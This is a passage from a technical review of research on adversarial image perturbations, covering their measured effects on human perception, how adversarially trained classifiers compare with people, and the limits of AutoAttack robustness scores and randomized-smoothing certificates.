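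Nearly 400 participants in each experiment made 96 choices apiece. On average across the four budgets, they chose the predicted picture about 53 to 55% of the time in the first experiment and 55 to 57% in the other two. The bias grew with the budget but was already statistically reliable at 2 steps, where Cohen's d was about 0.2 in each experiment and people in the third experiment chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials.

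An effect this small is too small to detect in any one person's answers. If the 96 choices were spread evenly over the budgets, each participant made 24 at 2 steps, and a rate of 52% adds only about half a predicted choice to the 12 expected by chance. Across 389 participants, it adds about 187 to the 4,668 expected by chance, nearly four times the typical random fluctuation.

Elsayed and Mozer (2024) add in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They are therefore less likely than participants in the earlier experiments to have deliberately guessed from visible features, at least at the smallest budget. At 16 steps, people can often see the perturbation when they look for it, so some may have guessed from visible features, as in the earlier experiments. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that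 more visible perturbations had more influence, but they measured visibility with MS-SSIM, which predicts only moderately well what people detect.

Another of their experiments shows that influence also depends on which kind of network the perturbation came from. At a budget of 16 steps, people compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which look for local patterns, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image. Both were aimed at the same category, and people judged the self-attention version more like that category about 60 to 63% of the time. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength. A pixel budget therefore doesn't determine how much a change influences people or how visible it is.

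### Why naming can miss a bias

People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even at 16 steps. Under a simple version of signal detection theory, this is compatible with the bias in the paired task.

Suppose viewers' impression of how cat-like a photograph of a vase is varies from glance to glance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A viewer says "cat" only if the impression passes a threshold, which is 5 units above the photograph's average. A perturbation then raises that average by 0.2.

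- When people name the photograph at leisure, the chance that they say "cat" rises from Φ(−5) to Φ(−4.8). Both are below one in a million, so no practical experiment could find the difference.
- If a very brief display leaves the photograph only 1 unit short of the level, the share of people who say "cat" rises from Φ(−1), or 16%, to Φ(−0.8), or 21%.
- If people see the altered photograph beside an unaltered copy and must choose the more cat-like one, the level no longer matters. They choose the altered one with probability Φ(0.2/√2), or about 56%.

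The numbers are illustrative, but they produce effects about as large as the measured ones. In the paired task, the obvious content of the photograph is the same on both sides, so even a weak signal can determine the choice.

Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, found the same gap in hearing. They used distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition program recognized but that nobody in an earlier study could write down. Their participants could still tell the commands from the same clips played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and answer simple sums. Lepori and Firestone conclude that comparisons between people and machines need such sensitive tests, because people's descriptions can understate what they perceived.

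However, a sensitive test forces people to use information that they might otherwise ignore. People don't normally have to decide which of two pictures of omelettes looks more like a cat, so the result doesn't show that the perturbation would affect them in everyday life.

### People and networks at the same budget

Researchers can give a network the same paired task as people and compare the results directly. At 2 steps, a network not used to design the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time, and people made it 52% of the time. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5 for the network and about 0.07 for people, roughly a 20-fold difference. Some participants' inattention may have moved the human figure closer to 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

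In ordinary naming tasks, the gap between networks and people is even wider. In the 2018 experiment, one of the networks used to design the perturbations classified none of the attacked images correctly, but it classified more than 90% of the images with the flipped perturbation correctly. People lost only a few points of accuracy, even though they saw each photograph for less than a tenth of a second.

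Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, repeated the 2018 method without the strict time limit. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, and monkey faces and noise patterns to look like human faces. Participants saw each picture for at least a second, then chose between two categories. The root-mean-square change was 14 to 28 steps per pixel value, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. Even at the top of this range, perturbations designed to fool networks had little effect on people.

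Perturbations of these sizes could change people's answers, but only when they were made with other methods. The best method for turning human faces into monkey faces used a model fitted to recordings from a monkey's brain. With the largest perturbations, people categorised 64% of its images as monkey faces. This figure measures how often people's answers changed, so we can't tell from it whether they were fooled or the picture had really come to show a monkey.

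Yuan and colleagues report that people needed over 100 times as much change as networks to switch their answers between human and monkey faces. This ratio uses mean squared error, which exaggerates differences in size. Taking the square root gives the average change needed for half of the images to fool each group, which was about 1.4 and 2.1 steps for networks and 27 and 23 steps for people with the most effective method. Networks were therefore about 11 to 19 times as sensitive. When the starting image was noise, however, people saw faces after much smaller changes than the networks did. People readily see faces in random patterns, and they had been told to look for faces, whereas the networks had to rank "human face" above 1,000 other categories.

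In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained a similar result with nine animal categories and displays of 200 milliseconds. Perturbations from a standard network left people's answers almost unchanged up to an L2 distance of 30 (an average change of about 20 steps), but those from adversarially trained networks changed many answers. The table includes only perturbations designed with networks that were not adversarially trained.

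| Study | Size of the change | Viewing time | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | up to 32 steps | 63–71 ms | 4–9 points more errors than with the flipped perturbation | test networks fooled 57–89% of the time |
| Gaziv and colleagues | average of up to about 20 steps | 200 ms | almost none | a similar network was very sensitive |
| Yuan and colleagues | average of 14–28 steps | at least 1 second | little | half of face images changed category at about 1.4–2.1 steps |
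| Veerabadran and colleagues | up to 2 steps | unlimited | 52% predicted choices in pairs | 85.3% predicted choices in pairs |

These comparisons favour people in one respect, because the perturbations were designed to fool networks. Perturbations designed using a better model of human vision might influence people more.

Recordings from monkeys suggest that a better model could make small perturbations much more effective. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, attacked individual recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They perturbed images using a network that predicted each site's response, showed a monkey each image for a tenth of a second, and retrained the network on the recordings. Between the second and sixth days, the change in firing caused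 by the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

By the end, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained ones. Changing an image by about two steps on average could make a site respond as strongly to a category it normally ignored as to its preferred category. Guo and colleagues ask how vision can seem so robust when its parts are so sensitive.

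Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that this is a puzzle only if single neurons represent whole categories. If the brain spreads the information over many neurons, an attack on one can fail to affect what the animal sees. They assume that the monkey's behaviour would not have changed, which the experiment did not test. Yuan and colleagues' recordings support the distinction between one site and many. When Yuan and colleagues read the category from many face-selective neurons together, only 0.6% of noise images with perturbations designed for networks registered as faces, about the same as for unaltered noise.

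The corresponding brain measurements in people are still missing. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses models fitted to human brain scans to study targeted noise that fell below the detection threshold in a pilot experiment. It describes the effect of such noise on real brain responses as unknown.

### Noticing and being influenced

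A person can notice a perturbation without being influenced by it. Yuan and colleagues describe their strongest perturbations as easy to see, but the ones made for networks hardly changed people's answers.

It also seems possible for a change to influence people who can barely detect it. In Laidlaw and colleagues' detection study, people could barely detect an attack at 2 steps. At the same budget, Veerabadran and colleagues' participants made the predicted choice slightly more often. This evidence is indirect because the attacks and viewing conditions differed, and the second study compared two altered pictures without testing whether people could tell either from the original. But whoever writes a specification can't infer from a low detection rate that a change has no influence.

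Asking people whether two images differ tests whether they can see a perturbation, not whether it influences them. To test for influence, researchers need to compare the altered image with another that has a perturbation of similar size but a different target, and ask people about each target in turn.

A weak bias in people's choices doesn't affect an ordinary robustness score. If people choose an altered vase as the more cat-like picture 52% of the time but all of them still call it a vase, a model that labels it "cat" is wrong. But the bias contradicts any claim that the perturbation has no effect on people. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility that an attacker could make a politician's photograph seem more trustworthy, and that a weak effect could add up over a large population. This remains speculation, because they tested only physical categories such as cats and trucks.

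An average also hides differences between people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human* (2025) generates images that lie between two of a network's categories and uses them to steer individual participants' choices. In its experiment with natural images, training a model on the whole group's answers raised its accuracy at predicting people's answers by about 4%, and further training on one person's answers added about 2%. The generated images are meant to be ambiguous, so they don't test whether ordinary adversarial examples affect some people more than others. The results suggest, however, that an attacker who knew how a particular person tends to classify images could influence that person more than the group average.

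A study can also be too small to detect an influence. An experiment needs about 4,900 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 52% at the usual 5% significance level. A study of 20 people making 50 choices each would probably find no significant effect, even if the perturbation influenced them as much as it did Veerabadran and colleagues' participants.

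## Do models trained for norm robustness classify as people do?

Perturbations computed with an ordinary network barely affect how people categorise a picture, but those computed with an adversarially trained network can change people's answers. Adversarial training may therefore push a network towards the features people use. If so, a norm ball could be a useful training target even though it describes human vision poorly. Croce and colleagues' robust CLIP is one sign of this, since it matched people's similarity choices better than the original CLIP did.

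An earlier sign came from the gradient of a classifier's score for a category such as "dog", which lists how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) credits Tsipras and colleagues (2019) with discovering that these gradients line up with human perception in adversarially trained classifiers but not in ordinary ones. A large attack on a robust classifier adds features of the target category to the picture, while an equally large attack on an ordinary classifier doesn't. Gaziv and colleagues call the evidence for this introspective, and they tested the claim on people.

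### Steering people with a robust network

Their 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, at a width of about 6 degrees of visual angle, and chose among nine animal categories. The perturbations were generated using versions of the ResNet-50 network. Some were designed only to move the picture away from its original category, and others to move it towards a chosen one. The most effective network was trained to withstand L2 changes of up to 3, but the perturbations reached 30.

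A distance of 30 is about two and a half times the largest distance that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows on these pictures. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of size 30 makes little difference to people. Their error rate was 13.4% with the noise and 11.6% without it, according to the supplement to the study's published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

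At a distance of 30, the robust network's untargeted perturbations moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. With its targeted perturbations, people chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same distance, had no such effect. Targeting also worked on everyday photographs from outside the dataset (55%) and on pure noise (70%). At a distance of 20, the untargeted perturbations were about as disruptive when people viewed the images for 800 milliseconds as for 200, so brief viewing can't explain the errors.

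Perturbations had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected a second robust network of the same kind. Yuan and colleagues had found an 11- to 19-fold gap between people and ordinary networks on faces. The tasks differ, but robust training seems to have closed most of the gap.

For most of these pictures, people's answers change along with the network's, so the pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They are good evidence that people and the network share features. They also show that an L2 ball of radius 30 contains many images that people would put in another category.

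A robust network can also make pictures easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered pictures of animals to raise the network's score for the correct category. People then named the animals more accurately, increasingly so as the perturbation grew. Standard methods for improving lighting and contrast didn't help, although they changed the pixels more. The researchers also taught beginners to identify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, starting with easy, enhanced pictures and gradually making them harder. On new, unaltered pictures, these learners' accuracy above chance was 33 to 72% higher than a control group's. In a four-way task where the control group scored 45%, that gain would mean scoring about 52 to 59%. The gain came from choosing easier pictures as well as from enhancing them, so it doesn't measure the effect of the perturbations alone.

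Similar methods work on brain activity. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) reports that subtle image changes pushed activity in a high-level visual area of the primate brain towards patterns the experimenters chose.

### Pictures that a network treats as the same

In a steering experiment, the network determines the direction of the change to the image. People's answers can shift if even some of the changed features matter to them. The experiment doesn't show what other features the network relies on, or which features people notice that the network doesn't use.

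Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested which differences between images networks ignore, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until the activity matched. Every later stage then matches too, so the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would also give both images the same label.

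The researchers made metamers from 400 photographs in 16 categories and showed each for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Each experiment had about 20 participants. For ordinary networks, people recognized metamers from the last stages at almost chance level. Many of these images look like noise, yet the network classifies them as confidently as the original photographs. People also had trouble recognizing late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels.

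Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in every case, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. This improvement was not guaranteed, because adversarial training corrects a network that changes its answer when people wouldn't. Unrecognisable metamers, like invariance-based adversarial examples, reveal the opposite fault, where the network keeps its answer when people would change theirs. Adversarial training corrected this fault only partly, since late-stage metamers from robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, even though participants had only 16 categories to choose from.

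### Making two models disagree

A third method compares models directly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that two models confidently label as different categories. At least one model must be wrong, whatever people answer, so the search doesn't need to assume that a small change preserves the correct label. People can then judge the finished image.

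Both models can also be wrong. In the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong".

In the experiment on CIFAR-10 categories, 60 people rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten categories. Two adversarially trained networks, one trained against L2 perturbations and one against L∞ perturbations, predicted these ratings better than the ordinary networks. A model that also learned what images in general look like predicted them better still, but no model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's average ratings did.

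Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out a limitation of that experiment. When the search targeted disagreements between two robust models, people often couldn't recognise anything in the resulting images. A classifier that labels a meaningless pattern as a cat is making an error, but nobody trained it to tell such patterns from cats. Testing whether it divides recognisable objects into the same categories as people requires images that people can recognise.

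### Four robust models and 1,008 disputed images

Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among images that the image generator BigGAN could produce. BigGAN turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of category labels into a picture. For each search, they chose two classifiers and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 22 candidates at a time and moved towards those where each classifier gave its own target a high probability. The resulting images contain object-like forms, though some are hard to describe.

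The four classifiers had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 4/255. With eight categories, each of the six pairs of classifiers could be given two different targets in 56 ways, for 336 assignments in total. The researchers kept three images per assignment, or 1,008 images. Eight searches per assignment produced 991 of them, so images on which two classifiers disagreed in these ways were easy to find.

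Sixty people judged 168 images each, without a time limit, and every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target labels and said how sure they were. They did not know that the labels were the predictions of competing models. The table shows how often each model's prediction matched a person's choice on the 504 images that targeted it.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Agreement with people (95% confidence interval) |
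|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% (47.3–55.3) |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% (44.5–52.4) |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% (46.7–54.8) |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% (45.3–53.3) |

The models matched people's answers no better than chance. Each person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. The models still scored only 45.3 to 54.5% on images where all ten people agreed, and 48.0 to 52.6% when people said they were certain.

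A second measure, which runs from −1 to 1, also included how strongly the models and people preferred one label. Agreement on this measure was weak for ResNet-101 (0.10) and ConvNeXt-L (0.15) and not statistically reliable for the other two models.

### Why the scores average 50%

Models with these scores can still agree with people on most ordinary pictures. Suppose two models each disagree with people on 5 pictures out of 100, and never on the same ones. The models then disagree with each other on 10 pictures, and each matches people on 5 of those. A researcher who kept only those 10 pictures would report 50% agreement with people for each model, even though each agrees with people on 95% of the full set.

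The design of this experiment also fixed the average score in advance. Each image came with two labels, one from each model in a pair, and every human answer matched exactly one of them. The two models' scores on their shared images therefore added up to 100%. Since every pair had the same number of images, the average over the four models had to be 50%, however well they matched people.

The individual scores could still have varied. If one model had matched people 86% of the time against each rival, and the rivals had split their other images evenly, each rival would have scored about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulations that a model with people's category preferences would have reached 85.5 to 87.9%. In the actual results, no split between two models was more uneven than 58 to 42, and none differed reliably from even. So none of the four was clearly closer to people, and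 for each model the search could find images that people classified consistently but the model confidently got wrong.

### Models that took no part in the search

To see how widespread the problem is, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking. These models were not used to make or choose the images, so nothing forced their average to 50%. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7 to 73.2%), while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 14-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to the particular people and images in the study. On images made with the other three models, each of the original four did about as well as the 17, at 64.6 to 72.0%.

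This answers the objection about selection only in part. Every image misled at least one robust model, and models with similar designs and training tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the images are probably harder for the 17 models than a random sample from the same generator. The 67.3% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often robust models agree with people in general. People also had an advantage, because nobody can search in the same way for images that mislead a particular person. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have such weaknesses too.

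The study shows that robust models differ from people. Because it included no ordinary networks for comparison, it can't show whether adversarial training brought the models closer to people, as the earlier experiments suggest.

### How partial overlap explains both results

The positive and negative findings are compatible if robust models use some of the same features as people but also use some that people ignore. In a simple example, people call an image "lion" when a feature s is positive and "race car" when it is negative. Model A instead uses the sign of s + a, and model B uses the sign of s + b, where a and b are different features that people ignore.

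- To steer an image towards "lion", a search using model A raises both s and a. The rise in s changes people's answers. An ordinary network might use s + 10a, and a search with a limited budget would then spend nearly all of it on a, leaving people unaffected.
- A metamer of model A only has to keep the sum s + a the same. If s falls by 2 while a rises by 2, the model's answer stays the same but people may no longer see a lion.
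- To make A answer "lion" and B answer "race car", the search needs a high s + a and a low s + b. Raising s helps with A but hurts with B, so the search mainly raises a and lowers b. People still answer according to s, which is as likely to favour one model as the other.

A third model, which uses s + c, does better on the disputed images because the search didn't target c. If s and c vary independently and equally around zero, this model agrees with people 75% of the time, and two such models agree with each other 67% of the time. In the experiment, the 17 models agreed with people 67.3% of the time and with each other 67.2% of the time. The example leaves out differences between people, which would lower the 75% figure.

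Feather and colleagues' results support this explanation. How well people recognised a model's metamers correlated closely with how well other models recognised them. This suggests that much of what a model wrongly ignores is specific to that model. Other models recognised metamers from adversarially trained models more easily, so the training seems to remove some of these peculiarities.

Adversarial training also doesn't directly constrain how a model classifies most of the disputed images, because it applies only near the training photographs and the generated images didn't have to be near any of them. A model can therefore be stable around every photograph and still place the boundary between lions and race cars where people wouldn't.

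### Does more robustness bring more agreement?

The models that best withstand norm-bounded attacks are not always the ones that agree best with people, which suggests that a norm ball is not a reliable training target. Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between robustness and how recognisable a model's metamers were, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust without adversarial training. The one that blurred its signals before reducing their resolution had much more recognisable metamers than the one with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex.

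Reznik and colleagues found no significant link either. Across their 17 models, the correlations of agreement with model size, ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. But with so few models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, so both studies could have missed a moderate link.

The norm and training budget may matter more than the final score. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, perturbations made with a network trained at an L2 budget of 3 influenced people more than those made with networks trained at 1 or 10, and networks trained under L∞ were much less effective for steering pictures than L2-trained networks. All 21 models in the 2026 study were developed to withstand L∞ changes of up to 4/255, so L2 training might produce closer agreement with people on the same kind of images.

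## What do current robustness scores and certificates guarantee?

Reznik and colleagues took their 17 additional models from the top 24 ImageNet entries on RobustBench, so the models were among the most robust classifiers available by the usual standard. That standard shows only that a fixed set of attacks failed, whereas a certificate proves that no change within the allowed set can alter the classifier's answer.

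Scores and certificates put bounds on a model's true robust accuracy, which is the unknown share of test images to which it gives the original label throughout the ball. The score is an upper bound because an attack can miss a weak point. The certified share is a lower bound, since a proof can fail for an image even when the model is stable on it.

RobustBench lists one network with both an accuracy under attack and a proven accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network labeled 32.64% of the images correctly under attack, and a proof covers 32.24%, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. But this small five-layer network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The top-ranked network labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack, but the ranking lists no proof for it.

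### How AutoAttack tests a model

RobustBench's scores come from AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard tool. AutoAttack has fixed settings because researchers who choose and tune the attacks on their own defence can easily end up with weak ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) names the four attacks in AutoAttack.

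1. Untargeted Auto-PGD follows the gradient of the model's training error in many small steps, adjusting the step size automatically, and accepts any wrong label.
2. Targeted Auto-PGD takes similar steps towards chosen wrong labels. Its objective doesn't depend on the overall size of the model's scores, because a very confident model can otherwise have gradients too small to follow.
3. The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong label.
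4. Square Attack needs no gradients. It changes random square regions and keeps the changes that make the model's answer worse.

An image counts as robust only if the model labels the original correctly and all four AutoAttack attacks fail. In the *RobustBench* tutorial by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a robust model labels 46 of 50 thumbnails correctly. An ordinary PGD attack leaves 29 of them correct. The first AutoAttack attack leaves 27, and an untargeted version of the second leaves 26. The score therefore drops from 58% to 52% with the same model and perturbation budget.

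Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, designers can tailor defences to it, and a defence can block its searches without making the model's predictions much more stable. RobustBench therefore accepts only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying. It also invites researchers to submit stronger attacks, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for them.

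| Defence (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | AutoAttack score | After further attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to an older network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, added to a robust network | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's features, which also hides some of the gradient from an attacker. The later attack computed gradients using a smoother approximation of that operation. The extra attack on the neural ODE model was simpler and used images that fooled the underlying network, which often fooled the full model too. Judged by the best known figures, neither defence made its network more robust, despite the apparent gains under AutoAttack. The underlying networks reach 73.71% and 71.07% without MeanSparse, and 66.56% without the neural ODE block.

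### The current scores

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the most commonly reported test, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). Bartoldson and colleagues have the top RobustBench score on this test, 73.71%, with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images. For ImageNet at 4/255, the top RobustBench entry is a Swin-L transformer with 59.68%.

The table omits a higher ImageNet result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on over a billion captioned web images. They began with small images and weak attacks and finished with full-sized images and stronger attacks, because using the harder settings throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. The network's accuracy was 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images.

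Small differences between such scores mean little unless the test images are the same. RobustBench scores one Swin-L model at 59.56% on 5,000 ImageNet images. Reznik and colleagues list the same model at 62.3%, based on a random sample of 1,000 images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, enough to explain the gap.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the wrong column of RobustBench scores when it names MeanSparse models as the most robust on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The scores it reports, 75.28% and 62.12%, are raw AutoAttack scores. RobustBench now gives the same models 73.10% and 58.92%, and neither ranks first. The paper's main finding doesn't depend on these scores. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

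Higher scores may be hard to reach. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy at 8/255 to at most about 90%, which is close to their estimate of human accuracy on the same benchmark.

### Randomized smoothing

The five-layer network's certificate has to cover the network's output for every input in the ball, which becomes very hard for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and certifying a new classifier built around it. *RRISE* (2026) summarises the standard version, published by Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

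1. Choose a noise level σ. Make many copies of the image x and add random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Run the network on every copy and count the labels. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common one.
3. Let p be the probability that the network gives this label to a noisy copy. If p is above ½, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

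R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, as z does in the formula for d′. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is about 0.64.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. Moving the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the network's boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the move, and the label's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, the probability is still at least 75% at a distance of 0.3 but could fall to 50% at 0.64. No network with the same p can do worse, so the proof holds regardless of how the network works.

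Nobody can measure p exactly, so the method estimates a cautious lower bound from the counts. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, p is at least about 0.867 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to 0.56. With 90,000 of 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. *RRISE* estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with up to 100,000 copies each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

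The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. That network has to classify very noisy images correctly, since σ = 0.5 is a standard deviation of 128 brightness steps, and it usually can't unless it was trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares three earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. Their certified accuracies were 10 to 13% with ordinary training, barely above guessing, and 56 to 70% when trained with noise.

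A certified radius also depends on the proof used to derive it, so it doesn't measure the distance at which a model fails. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a different formula, which also takes the probability of the second most likely label. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the top two labels, it gives a radius of 0.51 instead of 0.64, and the difference comes entirely from the proof.

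The same paper counts an answer within the radius as an error if it differs from the original image's label. Certified accuracy therefore relies on the same copied labels as an attack-based score.

### What recent certificates prove

Much recent work tries to avoid the huge number of noisy copies, and this can change what "certified" means. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison had 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method replaces the network near each image with a linear approximation and calculates how noise passes through it. A real network isn't linear over such a wide range of noise, so the radii are guaranteed only for the approximation unless a further bound covers its error.

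*RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict how often each label would appear among the noisy copies. It then corrects the predicted radii by conformal calibration, which compares predictions with measured results on a separate set of images. Such calibration normally guarantees that a chosen share of radii are valid across images like those in the calibration set. That may be enough to estimate a model's average robustness, but it is weaker than a guarantee for each image, especially if an attacker can choose the image.

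### Turning a radius into pixel changes

A radius of 0.64 is hard to picture because an L2 budget allows either a small change everywhere or a large one in a few places. With a radius of R, an attacker who changes k colour values equally can move each by up to R/√k on the 0-to-1 scale, or 255 · R/√k steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The table applies this to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. The last column uses the L2 budget from Wang and colleagues' tests.

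| Where the change goes | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.64 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value in the picture | 0.33 steps | 0.42 steps | 1.3 steps |
| One patch of 8 by 8 pixels | 9.2 steps | 11.8 steps | 37 steps |
| One pixel, all three colours | 74 steps | 94 steps | the full range |
| One colour value | 128 steps | 163 steps | the full range |

An 8-bit image file can't store a change of a third of a step. Changing every value by one step, the smallest change the file can store, has an L2 length of 1.52, so neither certificate covers it. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change about 16,000 values by one step each, roughly a ninth of the values in the image.

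By the same arithmetic, an L2 certificate covers an L∞ budget of ε only if its radius is at least ε · √d, where d is the number of values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states this rule. The paper's own certificates, at radii of 0.05 and 0.15, don't fully cover its L∞ budget of 0.05, even though an attacker can change only about 15 to 27 values in each input.

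For the 224-pixel image, √d is 388, so changing every value by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is only 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies are classified the same way. Certifying a radius of 6.1 would require σ to be about 1.6, a standard deviation of 407 steps, which is more than the 255 steps from black to white.

The mismatch is smaller on CIFAR-10 thumbnails, where changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74. A certificate with σ = 0.5 can cover that change if the network gives the same label to at least 99.975% of noisy copies. How much change an L2 radius allows per value therefore depends on the size of the image. A radius of 0.5 spread evenly over a thumbnail lets each value change by 2.3/255, seven times as much as on the larger picture.

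L1 radii look larger than they are. A radius of 3 on a thumbnail lets an attacker turn a single black pixel white, or change a quarter of the colour values by one step each.

### Visible and invisible changes inside each ball

The next table compares the L∞ ball of 4/255 with a smoothing certificate of radius 0.64. The striped patterns lie on a plain mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, viewed on a desktop screen at 60 pixels per degree. Their visibility is calculated from the same average-observer thresholds as in the earlier comparison with 8/255. The last two rows use Sen and colleagues' photograph of a cat, where the typical participant noticed a change to an 8-by-12-pixel block only at 35 steps.

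| Change | L2 length | Inside L∞ 4/255? | Inside L2 0.64? | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-pixel stripes, ±3 steps, in a patch 30 pixels wide | 0.54 | yes | yes | yes, over twice the threshold |
| Ten-pixel stripes, ±4 steps, everywhere | 6.1 | yes | no | yes, at least 11 times the threshold |
| One-pixel stripes, ±4 steps, everywhere | 6.1 | yes | no | probably not, 0.4 times the threshold |
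| Block on the cat, 9 steps | 0.60 | no | yes | typically not |
| Block on the cat, 30 steps | 2.0 | no | no | typically not |

Each ball contains a visible change and leaves out changes that people would typically miss. Combining the two certificates wouldn't solve this, because the last change is outside both balls. Each ball also contains invisible changes that the other leaves out, so a model with a perfect certificate for one could still fail on an invisible change in the other.

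If the viewer doubles the picture's size, the one-pixel stripes in the third row rise to nearly twice the threshold or more, but neither certificate changes.

As with attack-based scores, visible changes inside the ball don't weaken a certificate if the picture keeps its label. The certificate doesn't cover invisible changes outside the ball, which is a more serious gap for anyone who wants protection against attacks people would miss.

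### Rewriting a published claim

Bartoldson and colleagues introduce their work as an attempt to make classifiers "robust to imperceptible perturbations", and their abstract reports 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. A reader could easily conclude that their network resists 74% of imperceptible attacks. The paper defines its budget clearly and criticises it, so the problem is only in the summary. An exact version would be:

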